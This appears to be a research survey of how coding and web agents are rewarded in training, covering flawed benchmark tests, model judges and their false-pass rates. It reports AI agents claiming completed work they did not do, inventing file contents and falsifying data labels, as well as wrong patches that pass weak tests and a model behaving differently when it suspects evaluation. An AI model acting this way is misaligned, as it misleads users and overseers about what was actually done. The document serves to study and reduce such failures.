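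Three open collections made these methods popular: SWE-Gym in 2024, and R2E-Gym and SWE-smith in 2025. Of the three, SWE-smith is best known for planted bugs, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, credits it with turning existing codebases into reproducible training environments. All three are still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists them in its initial pool of tasks, along with newer open collections, tasks from commercial vendors and the developers' own tasks.

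The newer collections are much larger. *SWE-Universe* (2026) contains 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories, and its developers believed it was the largest collection of its kind when they released it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks and uses both mined pull requests and planted bugs. *GLM-5* (2026) reports far fewer, with just over 10,000 environments for real software issues in nine programming languages.

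### A training run on 3,606 tasks

Training on a small set of tasks can produce a large gain. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issues and tests. Its success rate on 483 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Snowflake, the company that led the work, reports in a shorter account, also titled *Arctic-SWE*, that this took 43,520 runs on one machine with eight processors.

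The reward depended on the tests and on how the run went. If an agent writes a malformed tool call, the software that connects it to its tools often replies with a hint and lets it continue. If the final patch then passes the tests, training also reinforces the malformed call. Liu and colleagues therefore ended a run with a reward of zero as soon as the agent wrote a malformed call. They did the same if it repeated a tool call or ran out of turns, and they required it to submit its patch explicitly.

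The training program itself was tested over many rounds on 160 tasks that the model could sometimes solve. One public training program without these conditions reached a success rate of about 70% and then collapsed by the eleventh round. With the conditions, the success rate reached 74.5% and collapsed later. Checking the model's raw output for format errors prevented the collapse, and further corrections to the software raised the rate to about 96%. Some of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from handling tools more reliably rather than from fixing harder bugs.

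### How often the tests are wrong

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were faulty. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

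OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, so this error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were perfect, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. The selection also explains why the audit found mainly false fails, since a task that accepts wrong patches is easy to pass and would rarely have been among the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one specific solution. For example, an issue in Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, was a request for type hints to appear in diagrams. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was added in the human fix but not mentioned in the issue. Any patch without a function of that name failed before the tests could check its output.

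In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems with a function that finds roots. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described problem correctly and still failed the tests. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

A model can pass tasks like these if it remembers the real fix. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task, for the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Training on a task like this would reward a model for remembering a project's history.

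In the same audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose developers at Scale AI had tried to prevent these faults. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that engineers built the environments by hand, wrote a list of requirements for each task, specified function names where necessary, and checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. The tasks are also larger, with gold patches that change an average of 107 lines across four files.

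Five months later, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Independent reviews by five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. An audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. This range is lower, but the audit counted only one kind of fault.

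By that time, the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 70%. Models must therefore have been passing some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were too weak or because the models guessed the missing requirements or remembered the fix. The reviewers did find weak tests, but the two groups disagreed about how common they are. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers working with agents in 4.1%. Both groups saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the benchmark may contain more weak tests.

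Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. The percentages are therefore hard to check, and other developers can't use the verdicts to learn which kinds of projects or tests produce the most faults in their own training tasks.

Scale responded with a revision rather than a retirement. On 22 September 2026, Scale Labs announced SWE-Bench Pro V2 as a cleaner benchmark that is harder to game, while accepting that tasks from open-source issues have real limitations. Liu and colleagues tested their agents on both versions, before and after training on a cleaned-up set of tasks:

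| Model | Version 1, before and after | Gain | Version 2, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.0% → 38.3% | 13.3 points | 37.9% → 59.7% | 21.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.9% → 39.6% | 7.7 points | 48.8% → 70.2% | 21.4 points |

On the old version, the larger model seemed to have learned much less than the smaller one, but on the new version their gains are almost equal. One would expect this if the revision removed tasks that a good agent couldn't pass. However, removing 30% of the tasks, even if the larger model had failed all of them, would raise its score only from 39.6% to about 57%. Scale must have removed more than 30% or made other changes that raised the scores.

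Training sets are much larger than benchmarks and usually get less scrutiny. The most relevant figures for rewards come from Liu and colleagues' audit of three training sets: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Of the 21,099 tasks they started with, 17,861 passed the standard check that the tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then received the gold patch and the tests for each task, wrote plausible but wrong patches, and ran the training program's own scorer on them.

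A wrong patch got the full reward in 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that had passed the standard check. Snowflake gives an example from Amaranth, a Python tool for designing computer chips. Python had renamed a class from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, and the task was to make the same change in Amaranth. The tests checked only that code could import something called `EnumType`. A one-line patch that made `EnumType` a second name for the old class passed all 20 tests without renaming anything.

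Another 4,028 tasks had tests that were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing, and in 926 the gold patch did not fix the issue. In 1,233 more, the tests required behaviour that the issue didn't mention, and the agent repaired the task by rewriting the issue. That left 7,500 tasks, 42% of those that had passed the standard check.

A language model decided which patches were wrong, so these numbers include its mistakes. It may have rejected patches that a maintainer would accept, and where it failed to get a wrong patch past the tests, a better attempt might have succeeded. The training experiments provide some independent support for the audit. Liu and colleagues also trained an agent on an equally large set of tasks that had failed the audit, and the agent trained on the 7,500 tasks that passed did better at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

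They also strengthened the tests of 4,889 loosely tested tasks and trained one agent with the old tests and one with the new. After 250 steps, the agent with the old tests passed every attempt on 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the other. But the agent with the new tests did better on tasks outside the training set at every checkpoint, so the old tests had made training look more successful than it was.

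Even so, the overall benefit of cleaner data was moderate. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on the 7,500 tasks, compared with 62.0% when trained on the original R2E-Gym tasks. Its best score on the first version of SWE-Bench Pro was 38.3% with either dataset. Most of the improvement came from the training program.

Tests can be improved in other ways. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the company's own pull requests, each of which had to pass 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review. Doing this for 800,000 tasks would be harder. For Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, experts write instructions that an agent follows to adapt the tests to each submitted solution. In the `find_flights` example, such an agent could find that a patch has no `lookup_day` function and test the same behaviour through `find_flights`.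 But a model would then have some control over what counts as a pass, and its mistakes would affect the reward.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can fix the bug and pass good tests, and the project's maintainers may still not want to merge it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing who or what had written it.

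METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. To make this adjustment, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. On average, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

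METR sorted the rejections by their main cause. Some patches did not properly fix the bug, and some broke other code. These are false passes, and better tests could catch many of them. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of the program's behaviour can't detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

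The maintainers also saw 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of these issues. OpenAI found a much higher rate of flaws, 59.4% of its selected tasks, but its reviewers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR's maintainers looked at particular patches, which may have contained real mistakes whether or not the tests were fair. METR's sample is also small enough to be compatible with a rate of up to 19%.

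METR does not conclude that the models can't write mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they would normally use, and all five models are now old. In training, a reward based only on tests gives a messy patch and a clean one the same score if both pass, so it doesn't encourage the agent to write code that people can maintain.

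The same applies to security, unless someone has written a test for the particular weakness. In the `find_flights` example, tests with ordinary dates would still pass if a patch inserted the customer's text directly into a database command, which might let an attacker read other tables. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells security training for programmers, had more than 30 models build applications and counted between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, depending on the model. It did not report how many were in code that had passed a project's tests, so the figures show only that models differ widely.

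Tests also do little to measure the scope of an agent's changes. An agent that fixes the bug and rewrites three unrelated files gets the full reward as long as the pass-to-pass tests succeed. A program can list every changed line in the repository, but it can't easily decide which changes were necessary, since a proper fix may involve many files. Snorkel AI's benchmark combines tests with several quality measures based on the practices of each project, and a training reward could do the same.

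### Scoring a patch without running it

Running tests is slow and requires a working container. An alternative is to train or prompt a language model to read the issue and the patch, often with the record of the agent's run, and estimate whether the patch is correct. The model doesn't need to build the software, so it can score changes to software that nobody has been able to install. It can also give different scores to two failing patches, which, like partial credit, lets GRPO learn from a group in which every patch fails.

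Kwok and colleagues use an ordinary language model for this and take its uncertainty into account. A model that chooses a score assigns a probability to each possible score, and a conventional judge reports only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues calculate the average instead:

R = Σ p(v) × v

Here v is a possible score from 1 to 20 and p(v) is the model's probability for it. Suppose the model gives each of two patches a 55% chance of a 15, with the remaining 45% on a 16 for the first patch and a 14 for the second. A conventional judge would score both 15. Their averages are 15.45 and 14.55, so the first patch ranks higher. The method also averages over several criteria and repeated readings.

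Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Conventional scoring produced ties in 27% of comparisons. In pairs of one successful and one failed run, increasing the number of score levels from 1 to 20 raised the share that the model ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. This is useful for choosing among several attempts, and the method reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified when used that way. But the model still misjudged more than a fifth of the pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Kwok and colleagues tried the method as a training reward only in robotics and mathematics, so their results don't show how well it would train a coding agent.

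In the 2025 paper that introduced R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues generated several patches for each SWE-bench Verified task and compared two ways of choosing the best one. One method ran tests written by a model, and the other had a model read the agent's runs. The tests often failed to distinguish between patches, while the model that read the runs was too easily influenced by style. Each method on its own levelled off at a success rate of 42% to 43%, but together they reached 51%. The model-written tests were not the hidden tests from the original pull requests, so the result does not show that reading the runs is as reliable as running the hidden tests.

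A model that is good at choosing the best patch can still be a poor reward. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trained a model to score coding agents' runs without executing anything, found that two scoring models could be almost equally good at selection and still produce very different results in reinforcement learning. Suppose, for example, that only the first of four patches is correct. One model scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both would choose the correct patch. Under GRPO, however, the second patch gets an advantage of −0.58 from the first model's scores and +0.86 from the second model's. Training on the second model's scores would therefore reinforce a wrong patch almost as strongly as the correct one, which gets +1.13.

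## Model judges that read the record of a run

When an agent works on someone else's website, the trainer has no tests to run and no database to query, but a model judge can still read the record of the run.

### What a judge receives and returns

*CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of judges for agents that operate computers, writes the record as

T = {q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ}

Here q is the task, each o is the agent's observation at one step, and each pair (r, a) is the agent's reasoning and action. For agents that operate a screen, each o is usually a single screenshot. The judge therefore receives only the parts of the world state that the agent viewed. If the airline agent never opened the page for the return flight, no screenshot will show whether that flight has changed.

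Designers choose how much of the record to give the judge, and some add a rubric or a reference answer. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on a personal computer, gives its judge the task, one rubric item, a list of the agent's actions and every screenshot in order. The judge is instructed to consider only that item and to assume nothing the record doesn't show. If a later step undid the work, the item fails. The judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict, in a separate call for each item. Other judges return a rating, which needs a cut-off before it can count as a pass or fail.

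Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) varied what a judge based on GPT-4o mini was shown of the final web page. When it was shown a screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it passed were real successes. The figure was 61.5% with a text outline of the page, 62.1% with both, and 60.7% with neither. In all four cases the judge also had the agent's reasoning and actions. Seeing the page made little difference, so most of the judge's verdicts probably depended on what the agent had written.

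### Three designs for web tasks

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a web agent, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites, and an evaluator. The evaluator is GPT-4V, which receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, and judges whether the agent completed the task. Researchers still use this procedure. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), for example, used it with GPT-4o as the judge and k = 15.

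*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found two weaknesses in this design. Long runs overload the judge with screenshots, and final answers often contain invented results. The paper's judge, WebJudge, first lists the key points of the task, such as the new flight date and the refund. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and discards those below a threshold. Finally, it judges the run using the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge doesn't use the final answer, so a false one can't mislead it, but it may miss that an agent found information but never gave it to the user.

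The Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed at Microsoft, splits the judgment into many smaller ones:

1. A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes a rubric of separate criteria with points for each. In early versions, a single call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done.
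2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
3. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions and text alone. It then scores it again with the evidence from the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores can expose something the agent made up.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects. In one run, an agent had to compare shipping costs for a car part and put the part in the shopping cart.
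5. The program adds up the points to get a process score, and the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This yes-or-no decision is the outcome.

The process score is

R = Σ points earned / Σ points available

with both sums taken over the criteria that apply. Suppose the rubric for the airline task gives 2 points for finding the booking, 5 for moving it to Wednesday, 3 for the refund, and 2 for requesting a voucher if the fare is non-refundable. The fare turns out to be refundable, so the voucher drops out of both sums. An agent that moves the booking but forgets the refund gets (2 + 5 + 0) / (2 + 5 + 3) = 0.7. If the refund page was down and the agent reported this clearly, it gets the full 10 out of 10. The outcome is still a failure, because the customer doesn't have her money.

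| | WebVoyager's evaluator | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screenshots** | All, or the last ones | Most relevant to the task | Most relevant to each criterion |
| **List of actions** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Final answer** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Criteria** | None | Key points | Rubric with points |
| **Result** | Yes or no | Yes or no | Process score and yes or no |

The extra steps take a lot of compute. For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier made 65 model calls, though most could run in parallel.

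### High agreement with many false passes

Developers usually report how often a judge's verdict matches a person's. *WebVoyager* reports 85.3% agreement for its evaluator on 300 runs when GPT-4V was given all the screenshots, and 75.3% when it was given only the last one. Xue and colleagues compared the same evaluator with WebJudge, using several agents' runs on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With both using o4-mini, WebJudge matched people's verdicts in 85.7% of cases and WebVoyager's evaluator in 78.7%.

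Judges seem to do much worse in *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, and Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges against the labels. The highest precision, the share of a judge's passes that were real successes, was 69.8%. That judge, based on GPT-4o, recognized 83.1% of the successful runs.

These results are compatible. Rosset and colleagues report that 356 of the 1,302 runs (27%) succeeded. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include about 273 successes and 727 failures. The GPT-4o judge would pass 227 of the successes and, given its precision, 98 of the failures. It would agree with the experts on 86% of runs, because most runs fail and it judges most of those correctly. It would pass only about 13% of failed runs (the false-pass rate), but 30% of its rewards would go to failed runs.

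The rarer success is, the worse this gets, and an agent in training may fail most of its tasks. Rosset and colleagues measured both kinds of error on two sets of runs. People at Microsoft labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, which came from Online-Mind2Web. In the table, false passes are a share of the failed runs and false fails a share of the successful ones:

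| Judge and model | False passes, Microsoft set | False fails, Microsoft set | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

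The Universal Verifier has by far the fewest false passes, but it rejects almost a third of the successful runs. It passes only 8% of failed runs, but most of the Browserbase runs failed, so many of its passes are still wrong. The reported rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded. The verifier would have passed about 12 of those and 7 of the 88 failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong. For WebVoyager's evaluator with GPT-4o, more than three quarters of the passes were wrong.

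Other tests also find that judges tend to be too generous. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges across web, mobile and desktop tasks and found that they accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. Even the best judge disagreed with the benchmarks' own checks on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, although some of those checks may have been wrong.

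### How far the runs explain the difference

*WebVoyager* doesn't report a false-pass rate, but its figures allow an estimate. People passed 59.1% of the agent's runs on the full benchmark. If they passed the same share of the 300 test runs, the evaluator's 58.3% pass rate and 85.3% agreement with people imply that it passed about 17% of the runs that people failed. Rosset and colleagues found false-pass rates of 45% and 60% for the same design.

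The change from GPT-4V to GPT-4o can't easily explain this, since GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better in the original tests. But the runs were very different. The original agent could take at most 15 steps, and many of its tasks were easy. Xue and colleagues sampled 100 of the tasks and found that an agent that only searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of them. They also found that the evaluator agreed with people less as runs got longer.

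All the runs in the newer test came from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. On the WebVoyager tasks, the Universal Verifier counted 0.82 invented or contradicted claims per run for Fara-7B and 0.42 for GPT-5. An evaluator that reads the final answer but not the actions is particularly vulnerable to an agent that often makes such claims. WebJudge's results also suggest that a judge's agreement with people depends heavily on the runs being judged. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of Xue and colleagues' runs but only 64% of the Browserbase runs, which came from the same benchmark.

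The labels account for part of that drop. The Browserbase annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons and could revise their judgment. They changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. The table uses the revised labels, which favours the Universal Verifier because the annotators had just read its output. Based on the reported rates, the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 30 to about 18. But even if WebVoyager's evaluator had passed all 12 relabelled runs, its false-pass rate under the original labels would still have been about 54%.

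The choice of model affected false passes more than the Universal Verifier's design did. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the evaluator's false passes on the Microsoft set from 45% to 10%. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier on GPT-4o, it passed 36% of the failures. They nevertheless attribute the verifier's advantage to its design and not to the model. The design does reduce false passes while rejecting fewer successful runs than other evaluators do. With GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier rejected 32% of the successes in the Microsoft set, compared with 44% for WebVoyager's evaluator and 57% for WebJudge.

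The verifier's rate of 1% is probably too optimistic, because its developers used the same 140 runs to improve it over 32 rounds of experiments. The Browserbase runs are a fairer test. Under the annotators' original labels, the verifier passed 5% of the failures there but rejected 62% of the successes.

### When people disagree about success

Some of those rejections were probably correct. One annotator gave an agent credit for finding a set of Brooklyn maps, and noticed only after reading the verifier's reasons that the agent had never given the user the list. In another run, the annotator accepted a list of services at UPS locations because it sounded plausible, though no screenshot showed them. However, people may also defer to a detailed explanation. Showing the verifier's objections to new annotators, without saying where they came from, could have helped separate the two effects.

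Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard. Before seeing the verifier's verdicts, pairs of Browserbase annotators agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of the runs and on whether the agent had worked properly in 72.8%. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs checked. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark had labelled as successes and judged 8 to be failures. In one of those 8, the agent had to open an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot.

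Researchers often correct for lucky agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side's labels are "success". A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Rosset and colleagues report that, with the revised labels, their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The verifier's κ with people was 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between people. With the original labels, the verifier's κ was 0.39, while the annotators' κ with each other was 0.57.

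### Errors that programs don't make

A program that can't open a file usually crashes or returns a fail, but a model judge may give credit anyway. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI tested their judge on the reference answer for a financial memo, which should have received full marks but scored 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge marked the chart items as correct even though it noted that it couldn't verify them. After Shi and colleagues added a vision model to process the charts, the memo scored 0.98. An agent trained with the earlier version could have earned the chart points with wrong charts. A simple precaution is to let the judge answer "can't tell" and to withhold the points when it does.

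Judges can also give different scores to the same work. Scale's judge gave three identical copies of one file 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the programmatic checker gave all three the same score. GRPO can turn small differences like these into large differences in advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three runs had produced these files, their advantages would have been −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, and training would have discouraged the first run and reinforced the other two.

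Xue and colleagues found WebJudge more stable. Over three repetitions, the success rates it gave the six agents had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. But a success rate can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, and GRPO depends on the individual verdicts. Repeating the judgment and combining the results helps somewhat, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on pairs of successful and failed runs, averaging 16 readings instead of using one raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 74.7% to 77.4%. The Universal Verifier can repeat its last steps and take the median process score and the majority outcome.

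A third problem is that rubrics can include criteria the task never stated. One agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric for the Universal Verifier also gave points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three items its score was 5 of 6, or 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold that Rosset and colleagues use for a successful process. A reward with such criteria would teach an agent to pad its answers with links. Rubrics can also deduct points several times for one mistake, for instance if an agent picks the wrong neighbourhood and then loses points for every hotel it finds there. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of their improvement in κ.

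Judges sometimes overlook a condition stated in the task. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Side effects were even harder to judge. When the GPT-4o mini judge reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time, so a penalty based on its reports would mostly have applied to runs without side effects.

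The choice of judge can also change which model scores highest. WebVoyager ran its agent on three models and had the same three models judge the runs. Claude 3 Opus gave its own runs a success rate of 61.6%, while GPT-4V gave those runs 52.8% and GPT-4o gave them 55.4%. GPT-4V and GPT-4o also ranked their own runs highest. This may matter in training, where a developer might well use one of its own models as the judge.

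### What judges can recognize

Despite these errors, judges can accept solutions that no one anticipated. The benchmarks' own rules were more precise than any of Lù and colleagues' judges, with 83.8% of the runs they passed being successful, but they passed only 55.9% of all successful runs. One WebArena task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence with the right answer, which a judge would easily accept. Better rules can fix such cases once someone has found them, as *WebArena Verified* later did for many tasks.

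On WebArena, experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The rules gave them lower rates, 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge gave them higher ones, 50.0% and 52.6%. Both methods also wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent first. Replacing rules with a judge may therefore only replace underestimates with overestimates.

Judges have a clearer advantage when the fault is visual or depends on meaning. Once Scale's judge could see charts, it detected that a model had drawn a loss as a gain and scored the work 0.35. The Universal Verifier caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a paper whose abstract gave 2.8%. A program could catch either error if its author had anticipated it, but a judge can compare the work with the source without a separate check for each possible mistake.

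Judges also work where the trainer has no access to the backend, including on old runs whose environment no longer exists. They are becoming cheaper to run. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots for WebJudge. This reduced calls to a large model to two per run and raised agreement with people to 87.0%. The judges trained for *OSReward* are almost as accurate as the most reliable large models, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

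Long desktop tasks remain hard to judge because the decisive evidence may be in only a few of many screenshots. *AgentHorizon* (2026) provides 523 successful and 850 failed runs for testing whether judges can find it. In other runs, the evidence may be missing. *SeekJudge* (2026), which uses a judge as the reward for computer-using agents, describes runs whose outcome isn't clear from the screenshots. A judge can't recover a missing fact by reading the record more carefully, but one that inspects the live environment, as in *VeriCUA*, may be able to look it up.

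## The agent's own account as evidence

When neither the database nor the record shows whether an agent finished its task, its closing message may be the only evidence. It is also the weakest basis for a reward, because the model being trained writes the message and can report a refund that was never issued.

Suppose the refund tool returns an error in all eight runs of the airline task. In six runs the agent tells the customer that the refund failed, and in two it tells her that the money is on its way. None of the eight databases contains a refund. A reward that checks whether the closing message reports a successful refund gives 1 to the two false reports and 0 to the six true ones. Under GRPO, each false report then has an advantage of +1.73 and each true one −0.58, so training makes false reports more likely. A state check would fail all eight runs, and the group would provide no training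 signal.

An agent can learn to claim success falsely without any intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever wording scored well. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which trains phone agents to collect proof of their work, rejects self-declarations because the reward encourages the agent to leave out its failures. Replacing a text search of the agent's message with a model judge helps little if the judge relies on the message, so WebJudge ignores it and the verifier from Rosset and colleagues lets screenshots override it.

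Some false reports come from an agent that has misread the screen. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tested a 35-billion-parameter agent on copies of well-known websites. Their checker read the database and a log of changes, but not the transcript. On the LinkedIn copy, the agent clicked Send on an empty note and said it had already typed the note. On the copy of Indeed, a job site, it treated the remote-jobs filter as on when it was off. It failed all six trials on each site. Honesty training wouldn't correct such reports, because the agent already believes them.

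### How often agents claim work they did not do

In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated shop, all eight agents sometimes announced actions they had not taken. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a more elaborate failure, in which an agent with a broken download tool invents the file's contents and saves them. A state check that only looks for a file would not catch this either.

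OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of false reporting. The first counts misleading statements in a model's final response to coding tasks, such as false claims that it completed an action, verified something, or still has work running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test, it made them nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the new family. In the second test, the task normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra and nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

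OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so the results don't indicate how often users encounter false reports. The ratios also don't show how common the behaviour is, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold.

A simulation of ordinary work gives a better idea of the scale. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model flagged 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's for low-severity misbehaviour. This category includes exaggerated claims of success but also other faults, such as ignoring instructions, so false completion claims account for only part of these figures.

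Anthropic tests reporting separately from the work by giving the model a finished record of a coding session and asking for a summary. The record contains failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that did not pass. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This test measures what a model leaves out of a record it was given, so the rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's.

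Both companies report large improvements between generations. But the tests cover finished models, and a developer who then rewarded persuasive closing messages could undo some of the progress.

Asking the agent again isn't a dependable check either. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low falsification rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

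### Confidence, agreement and self-grading

A trainer without any outside check can still derive a reward from the model itself. The reward can be the probability the model assigns to its output (confidence), whether an answer matches the most common one among the model's attempts (agreement), or the grade the model gives its own work.

Whether rewarding agreement helps depends on how accurate the model already is. Suppose a model makes nine independent attempts at a yes-or-no question. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time, so rewarding attempts that match it mostly reinforces correct answers. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 27% of the time, and the same reward mostly reinforces mistakes. Agreement is a better guide on mathematics problems with many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to differ from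 one another. A correct answer reached in only three of nine attempts is still the most common if the other six all differ.

Even there, the reward can stop tracking accuracy as training continues. It rises whenever the attempts agree more, even if they agree on a wrong answer. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get the full reward despite being almost useless.

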